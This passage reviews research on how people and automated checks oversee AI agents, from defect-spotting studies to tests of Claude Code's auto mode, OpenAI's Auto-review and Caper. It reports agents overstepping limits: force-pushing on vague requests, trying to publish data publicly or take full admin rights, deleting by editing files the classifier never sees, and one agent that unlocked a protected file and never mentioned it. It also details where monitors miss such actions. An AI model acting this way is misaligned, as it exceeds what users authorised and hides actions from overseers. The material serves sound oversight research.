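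The schedule that saves the most time may not keep supervisors attentive, because the model has no term for habituation or the prevalence effect.

### Finished code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, examines how often people notice a mistake when they do check. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions with a coding agent. One function totalled each member's charges at what appears to be a gym. Participants could move on only after the program passed a set of automatic tests, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

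The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement but passed the tests. In the remaining two it failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They readily identified the visible failures, according to the paper, which gives no exact rate. Those failures would have been hard to miss because nobody could continue until the tests passed.

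People who missed a silent defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Everyone saw their results after three tasks, but their confidence on later tasks hardly changed.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have revealed the defect they missed.

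| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 65 of 71 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 found in other ways |

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would only repeat a test that the code had already passed. Testing a cancelled charge would be better, but it still wouldn't check how the code handles refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should be zero and isn't. To think of that test, a person has to ask how this particular function might go wrong.

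Many participants instead asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. This can find mistakes, but it leaves the agent to decide what to check, which is the part of the job that most needs an independent opinion. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike. When they tested this themselves, the code failed.

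In five tasks, participants produced output that showed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In the tasks in which they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks or test runs would miss this time.

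People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the later tasks, but more of those checks addressed the task's particular risks. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them what to look for, or they may just have had more practice. At work, an operator may not hear about a missed defect for months.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short while. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, people did no better after a visible failure than before it.

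The 39% rate reflects these six defects more than people in general, since rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Some participants also said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. But the prevalence effect is unlikely to explain the misses, because four of every six tasks contained an error of some kind.

### Displays of what the agent did

A good record of an agent's work might help people who don't know what to check. Agents often provide an action trace, a list of the steps they took with reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of such traces at Microsoft Research. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web.

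In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the traces wordy, repetitive and hard to resume reading after looking away.

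For the next study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
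|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did poorly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a diagram of the plan won't show the mistake.

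The final study compared the ordinary trace with a new display built around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace and marked requirements as met, contradicted or unknown. Participants judged four answers, half of them wrong, with each display. The top two rows of the table show the counts implied by the paper's accuracy figures.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
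|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when identifying a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but not more of them, and those who missed an error were considerably more confident. The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

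With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, and the time saving could be due to chance. Many participants also used a browser to do the task themselves, which would tend to make the two displays look equally good. They said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that future displays might include features that force people to think before they accept an answer.

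A later study of a different display had a similar result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) built a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so that a person can interact with the pages as well as read them. Fourteen people used both the tool and an ordinary interface to check answers, half of which were wrong. On the tasks they got right, the tool cut the average time from 168 to 130 seconds. People also found the work easier with the tool.

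When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 68% of cases with the tool and 61% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.05 out of 7. Better displays may still be worth having for the time they save.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A supervisor can also follow the agent as it works and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this on websites with "dark patterns", designs that manipulate visitors, such as a box already ticked to allow data sharing. They built 16 mock websites, each with a different dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites through the screen, on the other eight.

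Across the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when acting alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. According to the paper's text, oversight improved results in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines.

Part of this success was due to the agent. In an earlier test without a human overseer, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which were also the hardest for people.

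| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40% | 25% |

Oversight helped with four of the five, but people still fell for the manipulation in nearly half of these cases. Each percentage is based on roughly 11 people, so it is imprecise. Participants also often avoided a dark pattern by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This kept them safe but left the task unfinished, which the avoidance rate doesn't reflect.

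People also paid less attention to the rest of the page. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks when they oversaw the agent and 59% when they worked alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then returned to the website and realised the bags might be too small.

The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching back and forth between them and often missing something. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent did what it did, which took effort they could have spent examining the website. These interview accounts don't measure how large the burden was. Participants also watched a recording that they could pause or abandon but not take over, which may have made them feel less in control than they would with a live agent.

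Newer agents may not remove the problem, since *DECEPTICON* (2025), a test of dark patterns on web agents, found that more capable models did not necessarily resist them better. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues were glad to let the agent fill in forms and search through settings, but they wanted to make spending decisions themselves. One suggested that the agent offer its top three choices and wait.

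## Experiments with forced pauses and required reflection

Better displays of an agent's work left people more confident but hardly more accurate. Another approach is to make people think before they can continue, for example by delaying the accept button, asking for their own answer first, or asking what could be wrong. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. In some experiments they clearly reduced how often people followed bad advice, but there is much less evidence that they improve decisions overall.

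### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea of making people pause and reflect before deciding comes from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need but fall for a bias or put the facts together badly. Hospitals can teach doctors about such biases in advance, or add a step when they make a diagnosis, such as a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite studies in which these added steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

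They suspected that people who get advice from an AI need something similar. People seem to decide whether to follow the AI based on their general opinion of it, instead of weighing each recommendation. Explanations can make this worse, because people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

To test this, they showed photographs of meals to 199 people online. Participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions because the AI overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some people got the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

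| Choosing the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Advice with a forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing devices recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. None of the three did significantly better than the others, so the experiment can't show whether waiting, deciding first or asking for advice works best.

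Accuracy across all questions barely changed, so if people did much better when the advice was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that when the advice was right, people answered about 67% of questions correctly with a forcing device and 72% without one. This is a rough estimate, and the five-point loss could be due to chance, but it matters for agents because most of their requests are harmless.

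Suppose the same gains and losses applied at other error rates. If a share *w* of the advice is wrong, a forcing device adds 19 × *w* points to overall accuracy and subtracts 5 × (1 − *w*), so it raises accuracy only when more than about 21% of the advice is wrong. If 2% of an agent's requests were harmful, the device would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points. It could still be worthwhile, since approving a harmful action usually does more damage than refusing a harmless one, but only if it did more than about 13 times as much.

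### Do people dislike the devices that work?

In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but both differences could be due to chance. They found the task itself no harder. These average ratings only partly support the researchers' conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced reliance on wrong advice.

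The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted the AI less, or liked the system less, did better when the advice was wrong. But a trusting person would probably follow more bad advice under any design, so this correlation doesn't show that an unpleasant design makes the same person more accurate.

Dislike of forced pauses or required reflection matters if people can switch them off. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such friction, but says that in routine work people typically abandon tools that demand more thought. That would be a serious problem for coding agents, where users can often grant blanket permission with one click.

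### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing devices to something closer to an agent's work, the plan an AI writes before carrying out a request. In sessions of about an hour, 214 people reviewed both the plans and the finished drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps.

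After giving a first opinion, participants in one group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and the rest just pressed "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

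People missed the fewest errors with the assumptions question and the most with the what-if question. That was the only difference in missed errors that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither question did reliably better or worse than the "Proceed" button.

A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between tasks and participants, ranks the groups in the opposite order from the simple averages. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with the button alone and 58% with the what-if question. The statistical model most likely predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, because it also reverses the results for the tasks. People did worse on plans with errors in the simple averages but better in the model. If the model did predict mistakes, the adjusted figures would favour the assumptions question. Unless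 the researchers confirm this, the experiment is weak evidence that the assumptions question works better than no question.

The results for effort are clearer. Overall mental load was about the same in all four groups. People who answered both questions found them more helpful than people who answered only one did, but they didn't miss reliably fewer errors. They also found the questions more mentally demanding than people who answered only the assumptions question did. The assumptions question alone, which had the best results, was therefore if anything the least tiring option, which counts against the idea that reflection has to be unpleasant to be effective.

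Separate interviews with 12 people suggest how the questions could help. Several participants had gone straight to the draft, and the questions prompted them to look at the steps they had skipped and return to the source documents. One participant noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source. A delay alone would give people time to notice this, but no guidance on where to look.

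### Pausing only when trust is high

A pause before every decision also slows down the decisions that didn't need one, so Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried pausing people only when their trust in the AI was high. In an earlier part of the study, doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

The pause experiment used school science questions, with 30 people in each group. Participants answered a question, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence level, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If they rated it above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer to the next question before making their final choice.

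At these moments of high trust, the pause made people more accurate. It also reduced inappropriate reliance, a measure that combines how often people switch to a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one. The paper's headline figures, up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy, come from showing people explanations for or against the AI's answer, not from pauses. The size of the pause's effect is uncertain because the groups were small and the comparison covers only high-trust moments.

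When trust was low, another group waited ten seconds for the AI's answer while a message said it was thinking. The wait did not make people noticeably more willing to accept good advice, perhaps because they had already given their own answer and had nothing new to consider. A pause after the advice lets people compare the two answers.

The experiment didn't include a group that paused on every question, so it can't show that selective pauses work better than constant ones. Some indirect evidence suggests they might, since reasons why the AI could be wrong helped more when people saw them only at moments of high trust than when they saw them every time.

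A product would also need a way to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from features of the interaction, such as the AI's recent accuracy. All five were poor at detecting moments of high trust. Asking operators to rate their trust after every request would add more friction.

### Where extra effort did not help

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested forcing devices in an experiment on biased AI advice about mental health emergencies, published in *Scientific Reports*. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, the experiment had 373 participants, and none of the three devices reduced the influence of biased recommendations on judgments of patients' risk of violence. The devices failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", the personality trait of being motivated to think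 hard.

Buçinca and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern. When the advice was wrong, forcing devices raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved about equally at the easier part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove. The evidence that only people with a high need for cognition benefit is therefore modest, although a pause plausibly does little for somebody who doesn't want to use it.

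The type of error may matter as well. Anyone who looks carefully at a photograph of a meal can see the bread that the AI missed. But a biased recommendation can seem reasonable for each patient, and thinking more about one patient won't necessarily reveal the bias, because it may show only across many cases.

Changing the form of the advice may work better in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Biased recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often when the emergency involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, decisions remained unbiased without anyone having to wait or answer a question.

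Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment also gives little support for requiring effort. 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points, for example towards a more expensive hotel with worse reviews. Separate software checked for manipulation. Some participants got warnings they could dismiss, while others had to write a reply before continuing.

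| | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

The researchers predicted that requiring a written reply would protect people best, but only the dismissible warning reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain. The difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant, so requiring a reply may have done no harm, but it showed no benefit to justify the extra work.

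Making suggestions easy to check may help people more than requiring them to think. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people shortest-path puzzles or texts to correct, along with a suggested solution. Some saw only part of the explanation and had to work out the rest. They relied less on wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but according to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution worked better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also mention five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the problem.

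### What happens after the first session

Almost all of these results come from a single session. Participants took about 15 minutes in Buçinca and colleagues' study and in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with science questions. A new kind of interruption may make people think because it is new, and the effect could weaken as they get used to it. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, people answered more questions about assumptions than they had to, so they were not just clicking through. But it was their first hour with the technique, and they could earn a bonus for good feedback.

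The emergency department study of a 2.5-second delay before doctors confirmed a patient's identity is more encouraging, since most of the benefit remained after two years. However, that delay only had to help doctors catch their own slips, which takes little thought. An operator seems less likely to give a fresh answer to "What has the agent assumed here?" the 500th time.

Required thinking could also have benefits that a short experiment would miss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite work by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina in which people learned from AI recommendations only if they actively considered them. If this holds for agents, requiring operators to think might slow them down at first but help preserve the skills they need to supervise agents later. Testing this would take months and require measuring how well people judge the agent's work without the requirement.

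### Judging advice and approving actions

Most of these experiments asked people to judge advice on a question they could also answer themselves. An operator can seldom do that for a single command, so asking operators to decide first would suit a plan better than a command. Before reading the agent's plan, the operator could write down the two or three things that must not change.

Mistakes were also much more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in an agent's ordinary requests. The simulated AIs were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions in the pause experiment and exactly a quarter in the meal experiment, and three of Ghosh and colleagues' five plans contained errors. An operator who has just seen 200 harmless requests has less reason to spend a pause checking the next one carefully.

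Srinivasan and Thomason told participants not to leave the browser tab, and the software warned them if they did, so they had little else to do during a pause. An operator at work can read email for ten seconds and then click "yes". Ten-second pauses on 100 prompts a day would take up nearly 17 minutes, whether or not the operator spent any of that time thinking about the requests.

Research on security warnings is closer to the task of approving actions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and others in which interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. They also cite brain-imaging research showing that people disregard warnings that interrupt another task, but are much less likely to disregard the same warnings at a better moment. A pause between two stages of a task may therefore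 be more useful than an equally long pause while the operator is writing something else.

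## Tests of automated checks that replace approval prompts

Forced pauses and required reflection give the operator more to do, whereas an automated check interrupts the agent instead. Claude Code's auto mode, one of the better-documented examples, blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers. In other tests, its miss rate ranged from under 6% to 81%, depending mostly on what it had to judge.

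### From a proposed command to a verdict

When an agent asked to "clean up old branches" proposes deleting branches on the shared server, Claude Code first applies any standing permission rules. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the automated check. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review, since the user can inspect those edits later.

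Nearly everything else, including the branch deletion, goes to the classifier, a second AI model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification couldn't influence its decision. But the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name of a job in a list or made it up. The classifier did worse on overreach when it was shown everything. It had the fewest misses when shown only the actions, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

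The classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with an instruction to err towards blocking. It reasons about the action only if that first decision is to block. A user can clear most blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was too vague to authorize it.

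When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to approval prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. After a false alarm, the agent therefore often has to retry only once, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

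### Misses and false alarms in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic published its first results on 25 March 2026. They cover 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, real overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

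The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allows some actions that the first stage had rightly blocked. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

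The test had only 52 overreach cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. The set also can't be used to compare the classifier with people, because some cases are in it only because a person caught them. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully reviews every action.

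Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are wrong. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, the classifier stops about 8 of them and blocks about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six is justified. The agent handles most blocks itself, but an operator who looks into them will usually find nothing wrong.

In a later two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of actions that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

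The separate set is good evidence that Anthropic didn't just patch the examples it was given. But Apollo designed the actions to be hard to catch, so Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't say whether the stricter version also blocks more harmless actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of what it means for a user to authorize an action in a task that runs for hours or days, which no miss rate can answer. It also notes that a check can intervene when the agent makes a risky change or only when the change takes effect. Intervening early blocks more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to stop the harm.

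### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

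Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is Anthropic's only comparison of harm in people's own work, but there are several reasons not to conclude that auto mode reduces serious harm by more than half.

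The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the software flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions, about six of the 10,000 would contain serious harm. If it flagged 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer, about seven would, and auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of serious harm. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

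Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so people who followed its advice would have had more opportunities for serious damage in their manual sessions. But people may give the agent longer and more ambitious tasks in auto mode, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Manual mode also doesn't mean that a person saw every action, because many users have granted standing permissions.

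The grading may favour auto mode too. When the classifier errs, it usually infers consent that the user did not give. A grading model that made the same error would classify a harmful action as requested and leave it out of the count. Having people check the grades would help, but Anthropic reports no such check. Randomly assigning new users to a starting mode and counting harm across all their sessions would address most of the other problems.

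Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, the agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. After each block, the agent found a safer way or asked the user. These would have been serious mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't say how many similar ones auto mode missed, and nobody can know whether an employee would have refused these three actions.

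### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results for auto mode, from tests run in the weeks after its release. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk is not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's verdict on each one with an answer key.

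Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a clean-up, it often got the same result by editing the underlying files.

The classifier did poorly even on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones, missing the other 70.3%, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts on these requests were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. But overreach tends to happen on vague requests, and the result fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier is weak at judging consent.

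The classifier, like a person reading an approval prompt, may be unable to tell from a command's text what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their alternative, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the working environment with no network connection and records what changes. A model compares these changes with the user's request, and Caper then keeps them or restores the earlier state.

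The tests used 682 development tasks with a built-in danger and 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for also destroys a file. Each of the 102 also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
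| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's advantage comes from access to the effects, not from being stricter. Without them, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous versions. Caper took about three seconds to reach a verdict, roughly as long as the same model without the effects. However, it can't undo anything that leaves the closed environment, such as an email, so it has to cut off the network first.

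The study tests auto mode's design more than the product people use, since both the agent and the models that judged its actions came from other companies. Malicious instructions from outsiders appeared in 275 of the tasks, so those rates reflect attacks as well as ordinary use. The friction also lowered the share of all 682 tasks that agents completed safely, from 57.4% with no check to 48.6% with Caper and 44.0% with auto mode, although auto mode ran in different surrounding software, which may explain part of its figure.

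### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second agent reviews only the actions that need to go outside it. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but they went to the reviewer instead, which allowed 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

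The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually sees the output of earlier commands and can run its own read-only checks. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it.

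Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. Its miss rate of 9.7% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real cases. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, which is OpenAI's measure of usability. The remaining 0.9% isn't a false-alarm rate, since some of the refused requests may have been harmful. Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can still ruin the project's own files there, much as it can through unreviewed edits in auto mode.

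### A sandbox or a second opinion

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, objected to auto mode when it launched in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). He argued that a model's verdict guarantees nothing because it can vary from one occasion to the next. He was thinking mainly of malicious instructions, but his argument applies to accidents too. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox, where fixed rules limit what they can do.

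By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it protected against malicious instructions. Anthropic's Cat Wu had told him in July that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't include a sandbox, which some people would prefer to either.

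Anthropic and OpenAI concede much of his point. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and lets users combine it with a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI accept that Auto-review trades predictability for flexibility. But a sandbox can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one inside the project, so sandboxes and automated checks do partly different jobs.

### What the operator still has to do

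Auto mode initially treats only the project folder and its linked repositories as trusted. Anthropic explains that the classifier blocks routine work, such as saving to a team's cloud storage, until somebody describes the company's other systems. These descriptions are in ordinary prose, so they are easy to write but hard to verify. Leaving the marker `"$defaults"` out of a custom list of block rules discards every built-in rule in that list. Claude Code can draft the descriptions, but the user has to accept or reject the whole draft before adjusting any of it.

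Automated checks can be hard for operators to understand. In most Claude Code sessions, the stated reason for a block is just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", so the operator has to find the command in a list of recent denials and perhaps look up the rule's wording. Sometimes the classifier returns no usable verdict and Claude Code blocks the action anyway. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user asks what sets off the reviews, whether they count against paid usage and how to turn them off.

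The operator faces fewer but harder decisions. After three blocks in a row, they see a prompt for an action the classifier has blocked, perhaps an hour into work they haven't followed. This is close to Bainbridge's case of the plant worker who has to take over without warning. If most blocks are false alarms, the operator also has good reason to expect another one. None of the tests of auto mode or Auto-review measured how well people answer such prompts.

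Operators also need to word their requests more carefully. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark in which Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of cases when the request didn't state what the agent was authorized to do, and in none when it did. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so it may go further on a vague request before anyone notices. An instruction such as "don't push" holds only while it remains in the conversation that the classifier reads. Claude Code can lose it when shortening a long conversation, so a boundary that must hold needs a written rule.

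When automated checks replace approval prompts, operators may know less about what the agent did. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes an agent that found a file it wanted to change was read-only. The project's instructions included a policy on protected files, but the agent removed the protection, made its edits and never mentioned it. Someone approving each command would at least have been shown the command that unlocked the file.

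### Checks that could catch the operator's mistakes

Some automated checks look at the state of the project, which could reveal a mistake by either the user or the agent. Before a command that would discard changes not yet recorded in the project's version history, Claude Code looks for such changes and tells the classifier what it found. This could help a developer who asks the agent to reset the project, forgetting an afternoon's work. Anthropic lets a user clear a block only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous, and somebody who has forgotten the work is unlikely to mention it. The check wouldn't stop a user who explicitly asks to discard the changes and regrets it later.

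Caper's approach could catch a wider range of mistakes. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the user asks for a database migration by name, unaware that the command also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it matched the user's request. Caper detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

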